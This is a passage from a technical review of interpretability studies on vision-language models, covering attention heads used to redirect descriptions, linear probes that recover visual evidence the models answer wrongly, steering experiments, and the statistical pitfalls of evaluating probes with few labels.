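In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) raise a more serious objection, which is that the control was a single random draw of heads. They tested how much such draws vary, again on Qwen3-VL-8B. They arranged four photos in a 2 × 2 grid, asked a question with four lettered options, and read the probability of each letter directly from the model. Their steering score is the probability of the correct letter when they force the heads to attend to the matching photo, minus its probability when they force them to attend to another one. A score of 0 means that the choice of photo made no difference to that probability.

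The gaze heads scored −0.003. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer scored from −0.34 to 0.84 across the experiments. Kadir and Sonntag also built 11 other sets of heads by varying the selection method, and none of the 12 sets beat its random sets.

The same heads give 83% control in one study and none in the other, possibly because of the lettered options. To choose a letter, the model has to match a photo to an option in the text, but the intervention stops the chosen heads from attending to text. Describing a panel doesn't require this matching. A small pilot at a strength of 3 instead of 10,000 fits this explanation. The gaze heads scored 0.31 and the random sets averaged −0.13, though there were only five random sets.

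Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether the model needs the gaze heads by blocking their attention to the image. This had no measurable effect on answers to questions about what a photo shows. They also selected heads by how strongly the tokens of a request like "Find the truck" attend to the correct photo. Blocking 100 of these heads lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to about 0.88, while 250 random sets of heads had almost no effect.

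Blocking attention at the question and option tokens accounted for the whole effect, while blocking it only at the final token had no effect. This is consistent with information moving in two hops, from the image to the question tokens and then to the final token. The gaze score measures only the final token's attention, so it can miss heads that work in the first hop. The gaze heads may be useful for redirecting a description without being necessary for answering other questions about an image.

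### Why it barely works in some models

Gandikota and Bau repeated the search and the redirection test in other models. The table shows the results with the best number of heads for each model.

| Model | Number of heads | Gaze heads | Control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
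| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The effect was weak in both LLaVA models and absent in Bunny. The researchers suggest that this is because these models have a frozen vision encoder, meaning its weights didn't change while the rest of the model learned to answer questions about images. Such an encoder might produce image tokens that describe a picture's general content but don't separate its regions well enough for a few heads to select one. Bunny is their most suggestive example because it uses the same type of encoder as Ovis, but Ovis's developers trained theirs further.

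They present this as a hypothesis, and the models differ in several other ways. Bunny has a different, smaller language model, and it tended to refuse to answer under stronger interventions.

Image size is another possible explanation. The LLaVA models take square images, so the researchers had to squash the strips, which left each panel 56 pixels wide in LLaVA-1.5. But the method worked on Ovis and InternVL3.5 even though the researchers squashed the strips for those models too, so squashing can't be the whole explanation.

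The problem could also lie in the method for finding the heads. The gaze score works only if the model can identify a panel by its position, such as fourth from the left. If the LLaVA models often get this wrong, the score will pick out the wrong heads. Checking how often each model answers the six panel questions correctly would help rule this out.

### Localization heads

There is good evidence that some heads in LLaVA-1.5 can find the right region despite its frozen encoder. It comes from Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (not the team that studied spatial IDs). They looked for heads whose attention maps outline the object that a phrase describes, which they call localization heads. The procedure uses 1,000 pairs of photos and phrases from RefCOCO, a set of descriptions of objects in COCO photos:

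1. Take each head's attention from the last text token to the image, and keep the heads that on average put enough of their attention there (at least 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B).
2. For each pair, mark the image tokens that receive more attention than average and group neighbouring ones into patches.
3. Compute the spatial entropy H = −Σ P_i log P_i, where P_i is patch i's share of the marked tokens. One patch gives 0, and two patches of equal size give 0.69.
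4. List the ten heads with the lowest entropy for that pair. Rank all heads by how often they appear on these lists.

Kang and colleagues needed only the top three heads. They smoothed the heads' attention maps, added them together and drew a box around the area with the most attention. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, this gave the right box for 87.2% of RefCOCO validation phrases, compared with 87.8% for Shikra-13B, a model trained to output boxes.

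The heads have to be the same for every photo. Choosing the three best heads separately for each photo lowered accuracy to 67.4%, because a compact patch of attention can fall on the wrong thing. A head that produces compact patches across many photos usually puts them on the object in question.

Reading a box from an attention map shows that the location can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. Gandikota and Bau therefore ran their redirection test on localization heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. With 10 heads, accuracy was 24.3%, compared with 45.3% for gaze heads. With 100 heads, it was 60.2%, compared with 83.1%. The top 100 localization heads and the top 100 gaze heads had 26 in common, about three times as many as expected by chance.

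This comparison seems unfair to localization heads. The original method computes the entropy of each head's attention map separately for each photo, but Gandikota and Bau first averaged each head's map over the questions about all six panels. If a head always attended to the panel being asked about, its average map would cover the whole strip and its entropy would probably be high. Their version may therefore have rejected the heads it was meant to find.

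*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* compares heads by blocking them instead. In all four models tested this way, blocking localization heads reduced bounding-box accuracy less than blocking the heads that attend to the object while the model writes its answer. These last heads also matter for other tasks. Blocking 20 of them in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy on Spatial457, a test of spatial reasoning, from 78.2% to 36.9%, while blocking 20 random heads lowered it to 76.4%.

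The same study includes LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, from a family that Gandikota and Bau describe as having frozen encoders. Blocking 20 of its heads reduced box accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%, even though the researchers had identified those heads in a different VLM built on the same language model. Given this result and those for LLaVA-1.5, a frozen encoder is unlikely to prevent heads from selecting a region, but it might still make it harder to redirect a description through their attention.

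### Attention maps and correct answers

Even an attention map that shows the right region may not indicate whether the answer is right. Mann and colleagues found no correlation between the sharpness of attention and correctness. In about 15% of the wrong answers they examined, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In about 22% of correct answers it was scattered, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. They also trained a small neural network to predict whether LLaVA-1.5's answers were correct from its attention maps in all 32 layers. On yes/no questions about whether an object was in a photo, the network ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 72.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a probe on the hidden states. However, the maps were averaged over heads, so the network couldn't pick out the few heads that track the object.

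Where the attention falls is somewhat more informative. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, attention to the correct option correlated with accuracy at 0.34 over 200 puzzles. But two attention maps can be nearly identical even when the answers differ. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) shows this for pairs of medical scans where the model answered correctly for one scan and wrongly for the other. The answer also depends on what information the attended image tokens hold and how later layers use it.

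## Models that encode the right visual evidence and answer wrongly

A probe can often recover the correct answer from a model's hidden states even when the model answers incorrectly. Researchers tend to conclude that the model has the evidence but fails to use it. On this view, the information normally influences the model's answers, but a competing influence, such as a learned association between bananas and yellow, sometimes outweighs it. Another possible explanation is that the information the probe extracts never affects the model's answers, even the correct ones.

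An accurate probe is consistent with both explanations, but steering can help separate them. If the model normally relies on the information, strengthening it should correct many of the wrong answers, and more than adding a random vector would.

### Clicks that land one patch too low

*Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) studied UI-TARS 1.5 7B, a VLM that operates a computer by looking at screenshots and writing the coordinates of each click. Each test image was a plain grey square, 476 pixels on each side, containing one smaller coloured square that filled exactly one image token. The coloured square could appear in 17 × 17 positions and five colours, which gave 1,445 images. The prompt named its colour, as in "Click on the blue square".

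The model hit the square in 413 of them (28.6%). It clicked one patch too low in 837 (57.9%) and two patches too low in 76. These counts give an error rate of 71%, higher than the researchers' figure of about 50%.

UI-TARS writes its coordinates digit by digit after a special token that marks the start of a box. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden states of this token and of the opening bracket before the first digit, using 80% of the images, and tested them on the rest. Around layer 14, a probe could recover the square's true position with an average error below 10 pixels. A click counts as correct if it lands within 14 pixels of the centre, so the probe's estimate is usually accurate enough to hit the square.

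Probes for the position that the model was going to click had errors of 16 to 20 pixels. The researchers conclude that the model holds both the right and the wrong position at the same time and selects the wrong one. But a probe could get a similar error from the true position alone, by always adding one patch (28 pixels). It would then be one patch off on the 413 correct clicks and the 76 two-patch misses, which would add about 9.5 pixels to the average error. Adding this to the error of nearly 10 pixels on the true position gives a total close to the error of the actual probes.

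A third probe predicted whether the click would be one patch too low, with a balanced accuracy of 80% in late layers. This is better evidence that the hidden states contain the mistake. However, each position appears in five colours, so a random split would put almost every test position in the training set too. If the model misses more often in some parts of the image, the probe could partly rely on position.

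The patching results do not rule out the rival explanation either. The researchers swapped hidden states between two images with the blue square in different places and measured the effect on the first digit. Patching the box-start token had its strongest effect in layers 21 to 25, while the probes for the true position worked best in about layers 12 to 16 and got worse from layer 20 onward. The researchers suggest that the late layers corrupt a good estimate. But the estimate in layer 14 might not affect the click if later layers recompute the coordinates from the image tokens.

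They didn't try steering. A simple way to compare the two explanations would be to add a direction for "one patch higher" to the box-start token, first at layer 14 and then at layer 23.

### The blue banana

When an image contradicts what a model learned in training, that training is the obvious source of a wrong answer. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave ten VLMs 493 images of familiar objects in altered colours, such as a blue banana, and asked what colour each object was. They counted a failure when the final layer scored the object's usual colour higher than the colour in the image. InternVL2-8B failed on 212 images and LLaVA-OneVision on 22.

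The researchers trained logistic regression probes at ten layers of seven of the models, using five-fold cross-validation. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. AUC was at least 0.865 a tenth of the way through every model and at least 0.987 halfway through. The early probes were about equally confident whether the model answered correctly or not. In InternVL2, for example, their average confidence was 0.958 when the model answered correctly and 0.961 when it answered wrongly.

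Whether these probes detected colour is less clear. The researchers describe the target as the visual attribute, but they report one AUC per layer for all colours together, and they write that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. The probes may therefore have learned to tell altered images from the originals, perhaps from traces of the editing. In LLaVA-Next, the early probe's average confidence was about 0.52 for both successes and failures, which is close to a coin flip and does little to show whether the model had encoded the evidence when it failed.

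Two other results are weaker than they look, because they follow almost directly from how the researchers set up the tests:

- Across the seven models, the gap between the two colours' scores at the final layer predicted the success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.847. But a success *is* a positive gap at the final layer, so a model with a larger average gap will usually have more successes.
- In nine models, the researchers replaced the hidden states of all tokens at one layer with those from the unaltered image, and 60% to 84% of answers changed from the altered colour to the usual one. But replacing every token's state amounts to showing the model the yellow banana, so this would happen at any layer.

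Replacing only the image tokens produced nearly the whole effect in the LLaVA models and 70% of it in Qwen2-VL-7B, while replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. The image tokens at those layers evidently still affect the answer. However, this experiment replaced evidence for the altered colour with evidence for the usual one, so it can't explain why the model sometimes gives the usual colour when the evidence for the altered one is intact.

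Steering is a more direct test. For three models, the researchers used 200 examples to compute a difference-of-means direction (altered minus original images) and added it to every token. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many learned features. They strengthened the 50 features most associated with altered images and weakened the 50 most associated with originals. The table shows the results on 293 other images.

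| Model and method | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers corrected | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5, difference of means | 12 | 86.0% | 87.4% | 6 | 2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, autoencoder | 4 | 86.0% | 88.1% | 6 | 0 |
| InternVL2, difference of means | 3 | 83.6% | 87.0% | 16 | 6 |
| InternVL2, autoencoder | 3 | 83.6% | 87.4% | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL, difference of means | 6 | 88.4% | 91.8% | 11 | 1 |
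| Qwen2-VL, autoencoder | 3 | 88.4% | 90.4% | 8 | 2 |

At least two thirds of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every case. The researchers also picked the best of five layers for each model by its results on these same 293 images, and they didn't test random vectors, so the net gain of 4 to 11 images could be partly luck. In InternVL2, adding the difference of means at layer 19 didn't improve accuracy, and adding it at layer 26 improved it by 0.3 points.

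The small gains don't necessarily mean that the models can't use the encoded colour, because the steering vector probably doesn't represent that colour. The altered objects have many different colours, so averaging over them should remove most of what is specific to blue. The resulting vector might represent something like "this object has an unusual colour". A better test would use a separate direction for each colour and add the blue direction only when the banana is blue.

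The accuracies in the table also don't match the earlier failure counts. InternVL2 failed on 43% of the images when the researchers compared scores at the final layer, but on 16% in the steering experiment. The 293 images came from the same set, so the researchers must have measured success differently in the two experiments. Some of the failures counted in the probe analysis were probably not wrong answers.

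Showing the model worked examples may also help it use the image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that increasing the number of examples from 0 to 16 shifted attention from image tokens that supported the usual answer to tokens that supported the correct one. The image tokens can apparently contain cues for both answers, so the competition isn't simply between the image and the language model's knowledge. The shift is consistent with the model making better use of evidence that was already there. But the examples normally come before the image in question, so that image's tokens can take in information from them, and the evidence itself may change too.

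### A vector for relying on the image or on prior knowledge

Steering could change how much a model relies on the image in general, rather than strengthening a particular colour. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a vector that does this in six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. Their benchmark has 3,049 images that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. They asked the model each question twice, once with the instruction to consider only the image and once with the instruction to ignore it.

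First, they tested whether the model retains the visual evidence internally. They trained an image generator to redraw ordinary photos from the final-layer hidden states of the image tokens, then gave it the states for pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Three models had almost never counted these legs correctly. Yet when two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures, they found the unusual number in 93.4% to 97.8% of cases. The generator was trained only on normal photos, so it is unlikely to have added the extra legs itself.

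This is good evidence that the vision encoder preserves information about the legs, but weaker evidence that the model encodes how many there are. A generator can redraw five legs piece by piece without anything in the model representing the number five. The final-layer states of the image tokens also can't affect the answer, because no later layer uses them. They show that the information was present in the image tokens at earlier layers, but not that it reached the final token.

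To find the steering vector, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 1,136 examples, because the original models followed both instructions on too few questions to study. They then patched attention outputs at the final token between runs with opposite instructions. The layers where patching mattered formed a band in the middle to upper part of each model. Qwen3.5-4B had the widest band, with 12 layers (10 to 21).

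Next, they trained a vector u of length 1, so that exchanging only the part of the hidden state along u between the two runs would also exchange the answers. To steer the original model, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set that part to a fixed value:

h ← h − (u·h)u + cu

One value of c is meant to make the model follow the image, and another to make it follow prior knowledge. Unlike adding αv, this method sets the component along v to c regardless of its previous value.

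The table gives averages over the six models. An answer counts as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the competing answer, and in the last column, both answers to a question must be correct.

| Condition | Should follow the image | Should follow prior knowledge | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with instructions | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% |
| Steering without instructions | 54.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% |
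| Fine-tuned model with instructions | 62.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% |
| Random vector without instructions | – | – | 5.9% |

Random guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time, so part of the rise from 14.7% to 37.7% only brought the models up to chance. The original models scored below chance because they often gave the same answer under both instructions. The first column is a better measure of whether steering helps a model use what it sees. Steering added 9 points there, bringing the models to just under 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

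The random vector may do very little, which would explain its score more simply than the researchers' interpretation that it disrupts the model. Without instructions in the prompt, a vector with no effect would produce the same answer both times and score zero. The learned vector clearly beats this control, so its direction matters. When the researchers required the model's written answer to match exactly, steering still raised the share of fully correct pairs from 8.2% to 17.9%.

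Since the vector came from a fine-tuned model, its success doesn't show that the original model has its own switch between relying on the image and relying on what it already knows. Steering also can't supply missing reasoning. The original models got both answers right for only 2.8% of the count questions and 0.5% of the weight questions, and even fine-tuning barely improved results on the weight questions. The researchers attribute this to the extra reasoning these questions need. A model has to conclude from a tilted balance that a pencil is heavier than a basketball, and relying more on the image doesn't help if it never draws that conclusion.

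The original models followed the same surprising fact 73.9% of the time when a sentence stated it and 45.7% of the time when an image showed it. They were about equally good at ignoring a sentence and an image. This fits the idea that the models have trouble converting the fact in an image into a form that can influence the answer, although a sentence also makes the task easier by stating the answer.

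### Knowing what a partner saw and deciding what to do

A model might use a fact to answer one question and fail to use it for another. Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, tested this with a cooperative game on an 11 × 11 grid, in which two agents hold levers that keep gates open while a third walks through. The model sees four to eight frames of the game and answers three yes/no questions. For an agent holding a lever, these are:

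- Belief: did the agent see the traveller cross?
- Knowledge: can the agent tell whether the crossing happened?
- Intent: should the agent release the lever now?

Agents can see only five cells away, so the crossing would be out of view in half of the cases. An agent should release its lever only after seeing the traveller cross, so a good answer to the intent question depends on the answer to the belief question.

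The researchers used 222 game scenarios to train probes and another 222 to test steering. They trained a separate probe on each attention head's output at the final token, then selected the 56 heads whose probes were most accurate on held-out training scenarios. The belief probes were 78% to 94% accurate across four models. To steer, the researchers shifted the outputs of all 56 heads by ten standard deviations along their probe directions, once forward and once backward.

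The table shows how often the answer differed between the forward and backward push, over 144 cases involving the first lever holder.

| Model | Belief direction, belief question | Belief direction, knowledge question | Belief direction, intent question | Intent direction, intent question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.3% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 33.3% | 29.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
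| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 41.0% | 40.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 31.9% | 29.9% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models encode what the agent saw but don't use it to choose an action, which they call a routing failure. The last column weakens that conclusion, because the direction from the intent probes never changed the intent answer, though it should be the most likely to do so. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that doesn't use beliefs when choosing an action from one whose answer to this question is very hard to change.

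The unsteered answers point to the second possibility. The researchers describe these answers as mixed, but in their detailed results all four models advise both lever holders to keep holding in every case. A steering vector could make "release" ten times more likely without changing such an answer. Measuring the probability of "release" would reveal such an effect.

It is also not entirely clear what the belief direction represents. According to the method section, the probes compared true statements about the game, such as "the protagonist saw the traveller crossing", with their negations. When the agent didn't see the crossing, the negative statement was the true one, so the probes could have learned whether the statement in the prompt is true instead of what the agent saw. Adding a "true" signal might well push the model toward "yes" on the belief and knowledge questions. A shared signal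 would also help explain why the directions for the three questions overlap, with cosine similarities of 0.26 to 0.58.

As a second test, the researchers tried to remove the belief direction from each head's output z:

z ← z − cσ(u·z)u

Here u is the head's probe direction, with length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the outputs along it. They tried c = 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and describe c = 1 as exact removal. Removal is exact only when cσ = 1, so c = 1 could remove too little or too much. The intervention changed the belief answers but hardly changed the intent answers. But if a model gives the same intent answer in every case, it will probably keep giving it after the intervention, regardless of how it normally uses beliefs.

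The other controls rule out simpler explanations. Probes trained on shuffled labels were only 47% to 52% accurate, so the real probes weren't just fitting noise. The same steering code raised accuracy by up to 60 points on questions about simple rendered shapes, so the code works. Twelve prompts, including some with worked examples, failed to make the models take into account what the agent could see. Qwen2.5-VL-32B showed the same pattern as the smaller models, and its best belief probe was 98.2% accurate.

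The belief question shows a gap between what the models encode and what they answer. When the traveller crossed out of the first lever holder's view, all four models always answered that the lever holder had seen the crossing. Steering raised accuracy on the belief and knowledge questions by only 2.7 to 10.6 points, even when the researchers chose the best direction and sign for each model afterwards.

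### Probe weights as steering vectors in driving scenes

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, compared probes with answers using the final token's vector after the last layer. The two are easiest to compare there because the model also computes its word scores directly from this vector. The researchers used a driving simulator to make images that differ in one detail, such as which of a truck's blinkers is on. They trained the probes on 400 images per class at each distance and tested them on 50.

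For the blinkers at 5 metres, the probe on InternVL3.5-2B was almost perfect, while the model's answers were close to chance. The researchers call this a cognitive failure. They use "perceptual failure" for cases where the information can't be read with a probe either. The choice between "left" and "right" depends only on information along the difference between two fixed output vectors, so information at right angles to that difference doesn't affect the answer, even if a probe can read it.

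Some of the information may instead affect the scores of words other than the answer. The researchers trained another classifier on the scores for the whole vocabulary, using 24 images per class. In several cases it nearly matched the probe by using words close in meaning to the answer, such as variants of "none" for "no". In others the scores gave it no useful information, or it relied on unrelated words.

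They also added or subtracted the probe weights while the models described 50 images per category. In the five general-purpose and spatially trained model variants, this steering made a person or traffic barrel appear in or disappear from the description in 94% to 100% of valid cases. The success rate for changing the number of pedestrians was 74% to 98%, and for changing the number of barrels it was 43% to 71%. In DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, steering changed the number of pedestrians in only 3 of 38 cases, although the probes could decode that number well.

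To calculate these rates, the researchers counted a success if any of the strengths they tested worked, and they left out images where the original description didn't mention the detail. More importantly, they started each test with a correct description and tried to make it wrong. The high rates are evidence that the models can use these directions when they describe a scene, but the researchers didn't test whether the same vectors would correct the wrong answers about the blinkers.

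## Why a probe fitted on few labels can look accurate

Many of the probes in these studies have more weights than training examples, so researchers judge them on held-out data. But held-out accuracy can also mislead, for example when a researcher has tried many layers or when the training and test images aren't really separate.

### A linear probe can fit any labels

There are 2³ = 8 ways to label three points "left" or "right". If the points are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the two labels in every case. With four points, no three of them on a line, there are 16 labellings, and a line can separate 14 of them. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings where one pair of opposite corners is "left" and the other pair is "right".

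Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the general formula, which is better known from a 1965 journal article. For m points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear classifier can fit is

2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For four points in two dimensions, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. When m is at most d + 1, the sum in brackets is 2^(m−1), so the formula gives 2^m, which is every possible labelling.

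A probe on 4,096 numbers can therefore fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, including random ones. With 8,194 examples, it can still fit half of all labellings.

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. If all the hidden states lie in a smaller subspace, the theorem applies with the dimension of that subspace (*Statistical learning theory of structured data*, 2020). Hidden states from plain synthetic images may come close to this, but a probe without regularisation can use even tiny deviations from the subspace.

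A perfect fit also doesn't determine what the probe will predict for a new image. With 60 training images, you could add a 61st with either label and still fit them all, so one probe that fits the original 60 perfectly predicts "left" for the new image and another predicts "right". In practice, probes often predict well because hidden states with the same label tend to cluster, which Cover's calculation doesn't account for.

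### A worked example with 4,096 dimensions

Suppose the hidden states for "left" and "right" form two round clouds in 4,096 dimensions. Each coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres of the clouds are 4 apart. The best possible classifier would use the true direction from one centre to the other and put the boundary halfway, 2 standard deviations from each centre. It would be right about 98% of the time.

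A researcher has to estimate this direction from n labelled examples, half from each class. Each class average then has a noise variance of 2/n in every dimension, so the difference of means has 4/n. That is small in any single dimension, but over all 4,096 the squared length of the noise adds up to 4 × 4,096/n. Nearly all of this noise is at right angles to the true direction, so by Pythagoras

cosine with the true direction ≈ 4 / √(16 + 4 × 4,096/n)

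Along the estimated direction, the two centres are only 4 × cosine apart. Accuracy on new examples is Φ(2 × cosine), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| | 60 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true direction | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy on new examples | 68% | 92% |
| Accuracy on the training examples | almost 100% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy on the training examples with random labels | almost 100% | 98% |

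Training accuracy is so high because each example helps set the direction. With 60 examples, each one makes up 1/30 of its class average. Its noise has a squared length of about 4,096, so its share of the average adds about 4,096/30 ≈ 137 to its score in favour of its own label. The real difference between the classes adds only 8. A new example lacks the 137, and its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 17.

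However, a probe that fits its training labels perfectly can still be a good one. In *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) analysed two classes with Gaussian noise and found conditions under which a classifier that fits every training label exactly also comes close to the best possible accuracy on new data.

Regularisation, usually a penalty λ|w|² on large weights, can help. With balanced classes, a very strong penalty turns a logistic probe's direction into the difference of the class means. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) found that for balanced clusters the error approached the best possible as the penalty grew. When some directions are much noisier than others, a moderate penalty can work better because it allows the fitted probe to give the noisy directions less weight.

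Estimating a direction from few samples is often easier with real hidden states than in this example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed steering vectors from 100 samples in text-only models, and most had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a vector computed from 500.

### A noisy direction is also a poor steering vector

With 60 examples, adding the difference of means to a hidden state moves it the full 4 units along the true direction, but also about 16.5 units in directions unrelated to the label. If the researcher scales the vector down to a length of 4, it moves the state less than 1 unit along the true direction, so the model's answers might not change even if the model relies on that direction. Failed steering with few labels is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the information.

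The random-direction control doesn't reveal this problem. A random vector of length 17 typically moves the state only about 0.27 units along the true direction, so the noisy estimate would still do better than the control.

A more useful check is to split the images in half, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine between the two directions. In the example, directions from two separate sets of 60 images would have a cosine of about 0.06 (0.24²), compared with 0.49 for two sets of 1,000.

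*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) applied this check to emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. The "angry" directions from two separate groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". When two emotion directions came from the same speakers, about a third of their apparent similarity was due to the speakers' voices. Probe directions fitted on the same images can look alike for a similar reason.

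### Choosing the best of many layers

Researchers rarely know which layer encodes a label, so they often fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. Suppose a model has 36 layers and none of them encodes the label. The researcher compares the 36 probes on 40 validation images, half of them labelled "left". Each probe should be right about half the time, but its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.25/40), or 7.9 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the best would average about 67%, which is 2.1 standard deviations above 50%. With one probe for each of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, the best would score about 76%.

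Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so their scores aren't independent, and the best layer would usually score somewhat less than 67%. The choice of layer may also matter less when the signal is strong. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on every second layer of four text-only models to detect wrong answers to medical questions. They used the same test questions to choose the best layer and to report its AUC. However, a median of eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped the best layer's, so the exact choice probably made little difference.

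*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

The remedy is to choose the layer on validation images and then measure accuracy once, on test images that weren't used to make any choice. If the activations don't encode the label, the chosen layer's accuracy will fall to about 50%. The same remedy applies to choosing a steering layer or strength. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead chose their steering layers on the test images.

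Nested cross-validation is an alternative when there are too few images for a separate test set. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into folds and tests on each fold after training on the others. The nested version splits the training folds again to choose which layer to probe. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) uses nested cross-validation for probes that predict whether a VLM will answer correctly.

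Its results also show that accuracy can be misleading when one label is rare. For one group of image questions given to InternVL3, the probe was 73.5% accurate but had an AUC of only 0.470. The model answered just 14% of these questions correctly, so predicting "wrong" every time would have been 86% accurate.

A small test set gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy even if nobody has used it before. A probe with a true accuracy of 90% would get 30 out of 30 right about 4% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 95% would do so about 21% of the time. A score of 21 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 52% to 83%.

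### Many tokens, few scenes

Counting tokens as separate examples makes a dataset look larger than it is. Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained their left-right probes on 90 images with three squares each. If each square covers four image tokens, the dataset has 1,080 labelled tokens, but they come from only 90 independent scenes.

A probe's predictions for tokens from the same image tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the measured accuracy less precise. Suppose 30 test images supply 12 tokens each, and whether the probe is correct has a correlation of 0.8 between tokens in the same image. The 360 tokens then measure accuracy about as precisely as 360 / (1 + 11 × 0.8) ≈ 37 independent tokens would.

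Splitting the data by token can inflate test accuracy more, because tokens from the same image end up in both the training and the test set. Suppose the 60 images in the worked example get random labels, so there is nothing to learn, and we train on one token from each image and test on another. If the two tokens share half of their noise variance, the difference of means classifies almost every test token correctly. If they share only a tenth, it still scores about 80%. Keeping all the tokens from an image on the same side of the split brings the score back to 50%.

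Researchers should also keep different versions of an image in the same fold, as *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) did when it trained probes to tell altered images from the originals. Separating the versions would probably have made the probes look less accurate. The two versions have opposite labels, so a probe that memorised the original would tend to mislabel the altered version.

### Labels that coincide with something else

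Splitting the data by image doesn't help if the label always goes together with another property, such as colour, position or wording. If the red cup is always on the left, a probe for "left" can succeed by detecting red, and it will do just as well on new images with the same pattern. Cui, Prakash and colleagues had this kind of problem because their images used a fixed layout.

Researchers can vary these properties independently of the label, or test the probe on data where the pattern differs. Mishra and colleagues found that the AUC fell by 0.21 when they moved their probes from one set of medical exam questions to another, but by only about 0.10 when they tested them on the same facts rewritten in a different style. They suggest that the probes rely partly on how a dataset is put together, not just on medical knowledge.

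### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe shows what score the procedure would give if there were nothing to find. Repeating this many times gives a p-value, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines as

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

With 20 shuffled runs, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

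The runs with shuffled labels have to repeat every step of the real procedure, including the choice of layer. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* shuffles labels only at the layer it has already selected, so this control can't measure how much choosing the layer raised the probe's accuracy. Nested cross-validation accounts for that effect separately.

The shuffling should also keep related examples together. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves the labels of whole sequences instead of shuffling them token by token. The equivalent for images is to give all of one image's tokens the labels of another. With matched pairs, a researcher can flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels.

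Ordinary shuffling can't detect a confound, because it also breaks the link between the label and the confound. Shuffling labels only among examples that share the suspected confound avoids this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this in text-only models, where a state's position in the text could help predict whether the model would succeed. It shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so the control probes could still use position. The real probes had a higher AUC than these controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B. For a probe that identifies the object a question refers to, the same method would shuffle labels only among objects in the same place.

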